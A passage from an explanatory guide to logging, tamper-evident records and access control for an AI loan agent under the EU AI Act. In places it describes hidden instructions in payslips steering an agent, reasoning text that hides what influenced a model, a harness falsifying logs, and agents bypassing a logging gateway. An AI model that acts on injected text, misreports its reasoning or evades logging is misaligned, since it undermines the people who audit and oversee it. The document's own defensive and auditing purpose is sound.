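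Any change breaks the match. When the bank's employee raised the minimum income from 3,000 to 4,000, the combined hash would have changed, and the bank would have known that the evaluation no longer described the agent its customers were using.

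## What should a deployed AI system record?

Only a log can show the bank who raised the minimum income and which applicants the agent refused because of it. The changed hash would not have shown either. Someone has to decide what the log records before anything goes wrong, and the AI Act and its supporting standards leave much of that decision to the provider.

### What the AI Act requires

High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in use. The amendment of July 2026 delayed the article until December 2027 for credit scoring, but the later copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* has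 the same wording. For most systems, the article does not list the fields that logs must contain. It does not mention model versions, for instance, although the bank could not have explained why it refused the woman without knowing which settings were in force.

Remote biometric identification is the exception. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. Their logs must record at least:

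- the date and time at which each use began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for each search that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Someone the police stopped by mistake could use these fields to find out which image caused the match and which officers confirmed it. The fields are much less useful for studying the opposite error. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum does not require it to keep the image, so nobody can later count these failures. But this also means the police do not need to store the face of everyone who walks past.

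Two further articles cover how long to keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies to providers, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so that law may set a longer period for the bank.

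The words "under its control" leave out records that another company holds. If the bank builds the loan agent on a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the only record of which model version answered each request. Neither article seems to oblige the developer to keep that record, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan agent. The bank would have to require this in its contract with the developer.

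Six months is also short given how late complaints can arrive. Suppose the delay between a refusal and a complaint follows an exponential distribution with a mean of nine months, so that a share e^(−*t*/9) of complaints takes longer than *t* months. About 51 per cent would then arrive more than six months after the refusal. To have the log available for 95 per cent of complaints, the bank would need to keep it for 9 × ln 20, or about 27 months.

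A written retention policy does not prove that the bank has kept any records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most medium-sized companies have a retention policy but often cannot show that it covers the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs. The bank could test its own record-keeping by picking a five-month-old application at random and asking staff to reconstruct the decision.

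### Two standards, both unfinished in Europe

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for building AI logging systems. The European draft prEN 18229-1 connects logging to Article 12. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the ISO standard supplies the technical specification, and the European standard adds the legal link that can create a presumption of conformity. The European draft refers to the international text for some of its requirements, so a provider will need both.

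According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. A German project page now dates the international text 2026 but still lists CEN-CENELEC's version as a final draft. The other standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is further behind. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), records that a 12-week enquiry on it opened on 28 May, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, vendors of credit-scoring systems will have about three months to adapt before their duties begin.

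### Events and traceability in prEN 18229-1

The May 2026 draft defines an event as a change in the state of something or in a particular set of circumstances. The change may be in the system's inputs, accuracy, security or data quality. An expected change that does not happen also counts, but most software logs only what happened and leaves investigators to notice anything missing. For example, if the bank's rules require a loan officer to review every large loan within a day, a missed review is an event. The system can record it only if it tracks the deadline.

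The draft repeats the three purposes in Article 12 and adds a fourth for the special rules on remote biometric identification. It then divides events into classes, which appear as clause headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Apart from biometric systems there are five, and the loan agent could produce events in all of them:

| Class of event in the draft | Possible event at the bank |
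|---|---|
| Helps analyse hazardous situations relevant to a system "presenting a risk" | The agent approves a loan after reading a payslip with hidden text |
| Helps analyse other hazards to health, safety or fundamental rights | Refusals of one group of applicants rise sharply |
| Indicates a potential substantial modification | The vendor replaces the language model |
| Supports monitoring after sale | Loan officers overturn twice as many refusals as in the previous month |
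| Helps the deployer monitor the system | The credit bureau stops responding, and the agent passes every case to staff |

The provider has to work out which events belong in each class and keep reassessing the list. This flexibility is sensible, because a loan agent and a surgical robot have little in common, but it also lets a provider overlook important events. For example, a provider that counts only new models as modifications might not log a change in the minimum income required for a loan.

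The draft also requires the provider to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and the hazards the provider has identified. One criterion is whether any possible harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If an AI system misses a tumour on a medical scan, the patient may not learn of the mistake for three years, and logs kept for only six months would be gone by then. A bank can reopen a wrongly refused loan application, but may not be able to undo the consequences if the applicant lost a home in the meantime.

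This rule is better than a single fixed period because it bases retention on how long harms take to come to light. But the provider cannot know when the last harm will emerge, and it has a reason to guess low because it pays for the storage. A standard could discourage low guesses by requiring the provider to publish its estimate and the data behind it.

For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The woman who was refused a loan needs more than this. A log could show that the agent was the approved version and was assessing personal loans, as intended, but omit the income limit it applied to her. The bank should therefore treat the definition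 as a minimum.

### Triggers and contents in ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970 covers what should trigger a log entry. The November 2025 draft on CEN-CENELEC's page sorts these triggers into three groups. The first comes from ordinary operation, such as a user's request, a software error or an unusual input. The second comes from automated monitoring, such as when a program detects an attack, unwanted bias or model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs). The third comes from human oversight, such as when a loan officer overrides a refusal.

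Risk determines which events the system has to detect and record. The provider must explain the criteria in the technical documentation, along with the accuracy of the timestamps and any limits due to storage or privacy. A system can also log more often when the risk is higher, such as during a cyberattack.

A typical entry in the draft has a timestamp, a source, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity rating. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German technical association, summarises the information that the draft requires. Much of it concerns errors, including failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery. That will help an engineer whose payslip reader keeps crashing, but it would do less for the refused woman, because the agent applied the wrong limit without crashing or reporting an error.

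The draft's information model shows how to arrange all this data, but it is only an example. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for the European work based on a 2022 version of the AI Act, went further and called for machine-readable formats with a fixed meaning for each field. Without them, a supervisor who examines ten banks may receive logs in ten formats and have to write software to compare them. The proposal also discussed sending data to regulators in real time. Commission observers thought this might be unnecessary and suggested storing the data in something like an aircraft's black box, from which investigators could retrieve it when they needed it.

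### An entry for application 7731

The woman's application took the agent 40 events to process. This is how the entry for the decision itself might look:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 7731-38 | Which event is this? |
| Time | 2026-03-12T14:02:07+01:00 | When did it happen? |
| Model and configuration version | Model 4.2, configuration 219 | Which model, instructions, lending rules and permissions were in force? |
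| Input reference | Payslip P-90417 and its hash | What did the agent read? |
| Output | Refused: income 3,400, minimum 4,000 | What did it decide? |
| Tool calls | 7731-12 (payslip reader), 7731-21 (credit bureau), 7731-33 (lending rules) | Which other software did it use? |
| Authority | Account loan-agent-3, for the consumer credit department | On whose behalf did it act? |
| Human review | None; not required for refusals | Did a person check the decision? |
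| Previous entry | 7731-37 | What happened just before? |

The configuration number is the most useful field for her complaint. An investigator can look up configuration 219, find that it differs from 218 only in the minimum income, and follow the link to the unapproved change request. The bank can then search for every refusal under configuration 219 to find other applicants whose cases it should reopen.

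The entry refers to the payslip instead of including a copy. This keeps the log small and lets the bank apply different access rules and deletion dates to the payslip. The hash shows whether the stored payslip is the one the agent read.

When nobody reviews a decision, the review field should say "None", because a blank might also mean that the software failed to record a review. The lack of review may also have legal consequences, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they significantly affect people. Its recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. When somebody does review a case, the entry should name that person. According to the IAPP, evidence of oversight also includes the reviewer's authority and what triggered the intervention.

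If each log entry records the previous entry's identifier, reviewers can establish the order of events when clocks disagree. If the credit bureau's clock runs two seconds behind the bank's, the bureau's answer may appear to arrive before the agent's request. The identifiers also make a missing entry easier to notice, although someone who can rewrite the whole log could renumber it.

### Four gigabytes a day

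Suppose the bank's agent carries out 50,000 runs a day, with 40 events in each run and 2 kilobytes of data for each event. The log grows by

50,000 × 40 × 2 kB = 4,000,000 kB, or 4 GB a day.

Over six months, that comes to 730 GB, which would fit on one ordinary hard disk. Five years of logs would take about 7.3 TB. Backups and a searchable index would multiply these figures, but storage is not a good reason for a bank to keep only six months of entries like these.

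The documents take more space. If each run includes one 500 kB scanned payslip, the bank has to store another 25 GB a day, or about 4.6 TB in six months.

Decisions about individuals need complete records. If a bank saved space by logging a random 1 per cent of runs, there would be a 99 per cent chance that any given application was missing. A random sample is enough for measuring average response times, and the bank can sample or shorten routine technical data such as memory use.

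Storage can still fill up or fail, and the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the technical documentation to specify what the system does when that happens. For the loan agent, the safest response is to stop making decisions and pass applications to staff. This may give staff more work, but nobody would be able to reconstruct decisions the agent made without a log.

### Delegation, several agents and long runs

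The sample entry is designed for one agent doing all the work, but the loan agent might delegate the payslip to a document agent, which then calls a translation agent. If the translation agent mislabels an annual income as monthly, the other agents may work correctly but with the wrong figure. To find the mistake, an investigator needs to see who delegated each task, what instructions and permissions went with it, and what came back. Several agents may work at once, so a chronological list is not enough. Each entry should also identify the run and the entry that started the task, so that the investigator can reconstruct the whole tree of tasks.

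*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper posted on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, argues that logging technical events such as inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording changes of authority, points at which a person is supposed to check the work, attempts to repair misunderstandings, who owned the final decision, and whether the system's actual role matched its declared one. For example, the bank might claim that loan officers decide and the agent only makes recommendations. If the log shows one officer confirming 600 refusals in an hour, the agent is in effect making the decisions.

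The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a real dispute, Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. These examples show what the extra fields would contain, but not whether investigators who had them would reach better conclusions. The paper's reading of Article 12 also goes further than the wording, which does not mention delegation or ownership of decisions. Still, the information is easy to record, because the bank already has to know which officer is reviewing a case, and logging the time spent on it takes only a few bytes.

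An agent that manages a loan for months may start under one configuration and finish under another, so every log entry has to include the configuration version. Many agents also keep notes for later use. A hidden instruction in a payslip uploaded in March could enter those notes and affect a decision in May, and an investigator could discover this only if the log recorded when the agent wrote and read the notes. When an agent shortens its earlier conversation to save space, the log should also keep the shortened version, since the model works from it afterwards.

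Careless logging of long runs can also use a great deal of storage. Language models usually receive the whole conversation again at each step. If every step adds 2 kB and the system logs everything the model receives, a run of *n* steps takes up

2 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *n*(*n* + 1) kB

It is better to store each piece of text once and record which pieces the model received at each step than to log the model's full input every time. If each step adds 2 kB of text, logging the full input takes 1,640 kB for 40 steps and about 1 GB for 1,000 steps. Logging only the new text takes 80 kB for 40 steps and 2 MB for 1,000.

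### Why the model's own reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. They generate this text in the same way as the answer, and it may leave out what influenced the decision. Investigators may still read it as an account of why the agent acted, since it is in plain language and often sounds sensible.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse,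 but an investigator who has only the reasoning from one case cannot tell whether it is complete.

The loan agent might write that it refused an applicant because of an unstable income when the applicant's address was the deciding factor. The bank can check this by running the same application again with different addresses. Suppose it makes 200 runs with each of two addresses, and the agent refuses 120 times with one and 60 times with the other. The difference of 30 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 21 to 39 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank can conclude that the address affected the agent's decisions, whatever reason the agent gave.

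This test needs the original input, the model and the exact configuration, so a log that lets someone repeat a decision is more valuable than one that only stores the agent's explanation. The log must also include the output, because a model can give different answers to the same input, and its developer may withdraw the version the bank used.

Reasoning text can still give an investigator leads, for example by quoting the hidden sentence in a payslip. The bank should keep this text but mark it as the model's output, separate from facts that other software recorded. In the woman's case, the lending-rules program compared 3,400 with 4,000 and recorded both numbers itself. If the only source had been the agent's statement that it had called that program, an investigator would first have to establish that the call took place. Some developers also provide only a summary of the reasoning, which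 is even further from what the model computed.

### Full records and privacy

The details that best help reconstruct a decision are often the ones applicants least want a bank to keep. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to store it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It also gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but not where the law requires an organisation to keep it. The bank therefore needs to state why it logs each item of personal data and set a date for deleting that item.

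The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 discusses de-identification, which means removing the connection between data and the person it concerns. The bank could replace names with random numbers and keep the key that links them in a separate system. Most engineers who read the log don't need to know who applicant 58213 is, and an investigator with permission could look it up. But the log entries are still personal data under the GDPR as long as the bank can reconnect them to the applicant.

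Removing names from a log may not hide the people in it. Suppose a log contains the birth dates, postcodes and salaries of a million applicants. About 20,000 possible birth dates and 5,000 postcodes make 100 million combinations. If applicants were spread evenly among them, about 99 per cent would have a combination that nobody else shared. Real applicants cluster in cities, so the true figure would be lower, but anyone who knew a neighbour's birth date could often find that neighbour's salary. Recording an age band and a region instead would greatly reduce the risk.

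Coarser data also makes it harder to detect discrimination. The bank cannot test whether the agent treats postcodes differently if it has deleted them, and it cannot compare refusal rates for ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity. As a compromise, the bank could keep the sensitive fields in a separate store, let only a small team use them for fairness tests, and report only the totals.

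The law sometimes requires deletion. Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, investigators who use biometric identification on stored footage to search for a suspect generally need authorisation, which they may request up to 48 hours afterwards. If the judge or authority refuses, the investigators must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. A log entry could still record the search, the refusal and when the deletion happened, without keeping the face or the name. Deleting the entire entry would protect the person's data but also hide the unauthorised police search.

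Keeping documents outside the log makes such deletions easier. The bank could encrypt each applicant's documents with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. All encrypted copies would then be unreadable, including those in backups that are difficult to edit, while the log would still show that a document had existed. This works only if nobody has kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the documents.

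Copies outside the bank need deletion dates too. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC 24970 draft allows third parties to have logs only if they can guarantee secure storage and delete the data when they no longer need it. An evaluator who takes six months of logs to study wrongful refusals might hold salary data on hundreds of thousands of people. The evaluator could often use a few thousand de-identified cases instead, and request the full record of an application only when something looks wrong.

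## How can others know that a log is complete and unaltered?

The entry for application 7731 helps the refused woman only if nobody has rewritten it, and several parties have a motive to change it. The employee who raised the minimum income could put a colleague's name on the change. The bank keeps the log and could add the missing approval after the woman complains, to avoid losing a lawsuit. If the agent can write to the server that holds the log, a hidden instruction in a payslip could also get it to delete the entries about that payslip.

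Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs but no cryptographic protection for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident, meaning others can detect a change even if they cannot prevent it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) considers four kinds of tampering: editing entries, deleting them, reordering them, and showing different versions of the log to different people.

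### A chain of three entries

The simplest protection is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash, the short fingerprint that also served to fix a secret test in advance, and the calculation includes the hash of the entry before it. For entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃,

*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂), *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃)

where ‖ again means joining two pieces of data. Here are three entries from the bank's log, with invented four-character hashes (real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters). The last column gives the hashes after somebody changes "credit-12" to "credit-15" in the first entry.

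| Entry | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March: account credit-12 raised the minimum income from 3,000 to 4,000 | 7c1e | b840 |
| 12 March: agent refused application 7731 | 29fa | 03d7 |
| 12 March: agent approved application 7732 | e65b | 91c2 |

An investigator who recalculates the first hash gets b840 instead of 7c1e. The employee could replace the stored hash too, but then the second entry's hash would no longer match, because the bank calculated 29fa from 7c1e. Correcting the second hash would cause a mismatch in the third entry, and so on to the end of the log.

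Someone who can write to the whole log can change a name in one entry and recalculate the hashes from there to the end, which produces a valid chain containing the wrong name. At half a gigabyte per second, recalculating the hashes for six months of the bank's log, or 730 GB, would take about 24 minutes.

The bank can prevent this by giving the latest hash to somebody else. If the supervisor received e65b on the evening of 12 March, it can detect a rebuilt chain that has 91c2 at that point. A single 32-byte hash is enough to protect all the earlier entries, because it depends on every one of them, but it does not protect later ones. If the bank sends a hash every midnight, the employee can still rewrite that day's entries until then.

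Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the positions, but missed those at the final entry because no later entry links back to it. It also detected none of the forks, in which the log splits into two versions that are each valid. When hashes were also stored externally, the system detected all the tampering.

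They recorded their hashes on a public blockchain so that organisations in a dispute would not need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that a time-stamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that already have an agreed auditor. A bank and its supervisor are in that position, so an hourly message to the supervisor would probably be enough.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

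A chain is awkward for checking a single entry. To connect the woman's refusal to a hash lodged that evening, the bank would have to hand over every entry in between, including other applicants' salaries. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the log has seven entries, with hashes *a* to *g*:

```
               root
             /      \
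         abcd        efg
        /    \      /   \
      ab      cd   ef    g
     /  \    /  \  / \
    a    b  c    d e  f
```

Here *ab* is the hash of *a* and *b* joined together, *abcd* is the hash of *ab* and *cd*, and so on up to the root. To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the bank gives the investigator that entry and three hashes: *c*, *ab* and *efg*. The investigator hashes the entry to get *d*, combines it with *c* to get *cd*, then with *ab* to get *abcd*, and finally with *efg*. If the result matches the root, the entry is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and the investigator sees none of the other six entries.

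The proof needs only one more hash each time the log doubles in size. For a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes, while the entries would fill 2 GB. For six months of the bank's log, about 365 million entries, the proof would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

The keeper of the log regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head replaces the hash that the bank gave the supervisor in the simpler scheme. When the log has grown, a consistency proof shows that the old entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the supervisor has a tree head with the root *abcd* from when the log had four entries. The bank now supplies the hash *efg*, and the supervisor checks that *abcd* and *efg* combine to give the new root. If the bank had altered any of the first four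 entries, it would have no practical way to find a hash that passed this check. For a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

A dishonest bank could still sign two different trees and show one to the supervisor and the other to the woman's lawyer. Each tree would pass its own checks. But if the supervisor and the lawyer compared tree heads for the same number of entries, they would find two different roots, both signed by the bank, proving that it cheated.

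### From website certificates to AI agents

These methods already protect the web. A browser recognises a genuine website by its certificate, a digital document issued by a certification authority. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for a bank's website to a fraudster, the fraudster can impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a system of public logs that exposes such mistakes. The authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time (*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, 2026). Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

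Browsers can refuse certificates that have no signed timestamp from a log, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log everything they issue. A bank could apply the same rule by building its loan agent to load a new configuration only with a receipt from an outside log. The employee could then not have raised the minimum income without leaving a record in that log, unless the employee could also change the software that checks for receipts.

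The weak point is again that an operator can show different people different logs. Laurie and colleagues say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. One safeguard is to use more than one log. Policies often require two or more signed timestamps for each certificate, according to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that builds the logging into the certificate itself.

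Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the approach from certificates to any signed statement about a product. Their architecture, known as SCITT, became a proposed internet standard in June 2026. For the loan agent, it might work like this:

1. The vendor signs a statement that version 4.2 passed the payslip test, with the hash of the version and of the test report.
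2. A transparency service checks the signature and its own published rules for accepting statements, then adds the statement to an append-only log.
3. The service returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof.
4. The bank checks the receipt, which it can do offline.

If a report is too large or too sensitive to send, the vendor can register just its hash. But the vendor can also register a false report, or leave out the thirteen tests that the agent failed. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Registration proves who made a statement but not that it is true, and they advise users to reject statements without a receipt from a service the users trust.

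Many people want to use SCITT for AI agents. In late November 2026, the IETF page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related documents, about half of them with AI or agents in the title. Most are individual proposals that the working group has not adopted, and several largely overlap, so agents' records probably won't have a common format soon.

### A valid log with an event missing

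These methods all protect integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the system recorded them. Completeness, meaning that every relevant event has an entry, is a separate property. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it contains only three of the four emails that the firm's mail gateway delivered.

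Zhao also proves that no check of the log alone could have shown whether a person approved every email. If the agent sent two approved emails in March and logged both, the log would be identical to one from a March in which it also sent a third email without approval and left it out. Depositing the log's hash with an outsider would not reveal the missing email, because the hash covers only the entries that the agent recorded.

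A claim about an agent is therefore much easier to disprove than to confirm. One unapproved change request disproves the bank's claim that somebody approves every change to its lending rules. To confirm the claim, an auditor would need evidence of all the changes from a source that the people making them do not control.

An agent runs inside a program called a harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a real coding harness and made the harness falsify the record while writing it. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but a separate record kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

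Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the harness dropped replies in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, for this reason or one other. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

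Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. The researchers altered one item in a copy of each of 115 records. The model that was best at telling altered copies from originals flagged 49 per cent of the copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people did worse, flagging 37 per cent of the copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

A complete and unaltered log can still contain errors. If the payslip reader misreads an income of 4,300 as 3,400, the hash chain will preserve the wrong figure.

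### Getting a second record

The bank can at least prevent the agent from controlling the log. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that approves or blocks an agent's tool calls and logs each decision on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. In tests with two agent products, however, the model used the products' built-in tools and never went through the gateway. The bank would have to disable such tools. It would also have to decide who runs the gateway, because an administrator with full control of a machine can usually alter any log stored on it. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes a Merkle-tree log for agents on personal computers and concedes that a user with full privileges could rebuild the whole tree.

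An internet standard for signed log messages uses sequence numbers to detect messages that go missing on their way to a central server. This method can't detect the omission of an event that was never given a number.

Comparing the log with someone else's records is a stronger test. If the bank's log shows 49,900 credit checks in a day and the credit bureau billed it for 50,000, a hundred are missing from the log. The comparison should run in both directions, because a check that appears only in the bank's log may be invented. Dai and colleagues tried this in 84 agent runs, with the rules fixed in advance. Comparison with an outside record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on the unaltered records. The model's developer had stored its own copies of all 708 requests and replies, which matched the outside record exactly. An operator who rewrote the outside record would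 therefore still have been caught, as long as the developer was honest and shared its copies.

Matching the messages in two records of a conversation can miss false information that appears in both. In another experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, so both records contained the same false result. A separate log of the test program's exit code showed the real result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The bank could similarly check the payment system, which shows whether money left the account.

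The credit bureau and the payment system would not record a change in the bank's minimum income requirement. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of important action. For its lending rules, the bank could use a system that another team runs and that makes its own record of each change. If both teams answer to a manager who wants to hide something, only a record kept outside the bank will help.

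Attested hardware can prove what program a computer is running, so it could show that the bank's gateway is running the published software with its logging intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work. It would make it harder to disable the logging secretly, but the agent might still be able to bypass the gateway.

Independent witnesses can sign each tree head after checking that it is consistent with the last one they saw. If the supervisor accepts only tree heads signed by several witnesses, the bank can hardly keep two versions of its log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes an AI logging system that has no witnesses or public service, and calls it only a local evidence mechanism. Witnesses can't confirm that a log is complete, because they see only hashes of what the bank recorded.

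### The cost for two million events a day

Tree-based time-stamping dates back to the early 1990s, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), and it takes little of a modern computer's processing power. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging system for AI-assisted work, records events 93 times more slowly with a hash chain than without one, but it can still record about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. The loan agent produces two million events a day, or 23 per second on average.

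| System | Measured result | Time to record the bank's daily events |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | 44,600 events per second | 45 seconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds per event (median) | 96 seconds |
| Zhang | About 400 actions per second | 83 minutes |

These figures come from the developers' own tests and are not directly comparable, partly because Zhang's system also checks whether each action is allowed. Even so, the slowest of the three systems could handle 17 times the bank's average rate.

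Bindschaedler and colleagues' records take up 512 bytes per event, not counting the documents, so the bank would store about 1 GB a day. Recording a hash on a low-cost blockchain after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events at the prices they assumed, or $46 a day for the bank. Recording one every 1,000 events, or roughly every 43 seconds, would cost the bank under $5 a day.

A second record takes more storage. The one that Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, though it could have been stored in as little as 1.08 times the space. At those ratios, the bank would need another 4 to 11 GB a day. That is still affordable, and getting the credit bureau or the model's developer to agree to share its records is probably harder.

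### Erasing an applicant without breaking the chain

A log that reveals every deletion is compatible with the right to have personal data erased if the chain contains only hashes of the payslip and the details of the decision. The bank encrypts the data itself and stores it separately. When the bank deletes that data and destroys the key, the log entry and its hash remain, so every later link remains valid. Kodathala's gateway similarly clears the encrypted contents of an entry but leaves the entry in place.

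An income, like the pass mark of a secret test, is easy to guess from a plain hash, so each hash again needs a long random number, which the bank should delete with the data. Each applicant's key should also be independent of the others. The system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch. Deleting an event's key does not make its data unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can calculate the event's key again, and destroying the batch key erases other people's data as well.

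It is less clear whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure. Aikebaier's *SoK* (2026) surveys this question for public blockchains, where nobody can delete the encrypted data. *When decentralisation meets regulation*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, discusses draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The draft advised organisations to keep data off the blockchain and store only proof of its existence there, but it did not address whether deleting all the keys could count as deleting the data. The EDPB published the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, on 7 July 2026. The bank is in a safer position than a blockchain user because it can also delete the encrypted data.

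Someone could also use erasure to destroy evidence. If the bank erased the woman's payslip while her complaint was open, the chain would remain valid, but nobody could check what the agent had read. The system should therefore record each erasure in its own log entry, with the reason and the name of the person who ordered it, and block erasure while a complaint is open.

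## Who may use the model, change it and read its records?

Blocking erasure while a complaint is open helps only if access controls stop the people who want the payslip deleted from turning the block off. For an AI system, these controls have to protect the model's weights, settings, safeguards and logs, and limit who can use the model.

### Identity, roles and conditions

Authentication confirms who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. The employee who raised the minimum income had signed in to a personal account, so authentication worked, but authorisation failed because the system let one person change a lending rule alone.

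A hardware security key is much stronger authentication than a password or a code sent by text message. A fraudster can trick a loan officer into typing both into a fake copy of the bank's website. The key instead signs the login using a secret that never leaves the device. Its signature covers the address of the site that the browser is showing, so a signature made on the fake site is useless on the real one.

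Role-based rules attach permissions to jobs, so that every loan officer may open loan applications. Attribute-based rules add conditions, such as the officer's branch and the size of the loan. A bank with 20 branches and three loan sizes would need 60 roles to cover every combination, but a single attribute-based rule could replace them. But to find out who could open application 7731 on 12 March, an auditor needs everyone's branch and loan limit on that day.

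Under the principle of least privilege, people and programs get only the permissions their work requires. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Suppose ten employees can each change a lending rule, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of their account to an attacker. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least one account is

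1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

With only three such employees, the chance falls to 3 per cent. If every change also needs two of the three, an attacker has to take over at least two accounts, and the chance is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

The real benefit is smaller, because one convincing email may fool two colleagues, and a manager who approves everything unread adds little protection.

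For the loan agent, the bank might set these permissions:

| Who | Weights | Settings and safeguards | Use | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | None | None | Submit an application | Obtain own data |
| Loan officer | None | None | Run the agent on assigned cases, override it | Read assigned cases |
| Credit manager | None | Propose or approve a lending rule, never both | None | Read rule changes |
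| Engineer | None | Install approved changes | Test with invented applicants | Read technical entries without names |
| Loan agent | None | None | Read one application at a time, call listed tools | Add entries only |
| Internal auditor | None | Read | None | Read everything |
| Model developer | Store and protect | Change the model after notice | None | Read its own service records |
| Supervisor | None | Read on request | None | Read on request |

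No one listed in the table may edit a log entry. The bank should also make it easier to tighten a safeguard than to loosen one. For example, any engineer on duty could stop the agent, but restarting it or switching off the filter for hidden text would take two people.

### Protecting the weights

The bank's controls depend on the developer keeping the weights safe. The developer's logs will not show what a thief does with a stolen copy.

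Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in a 2024 report for RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and proposed five security levels. They defined each level by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
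| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
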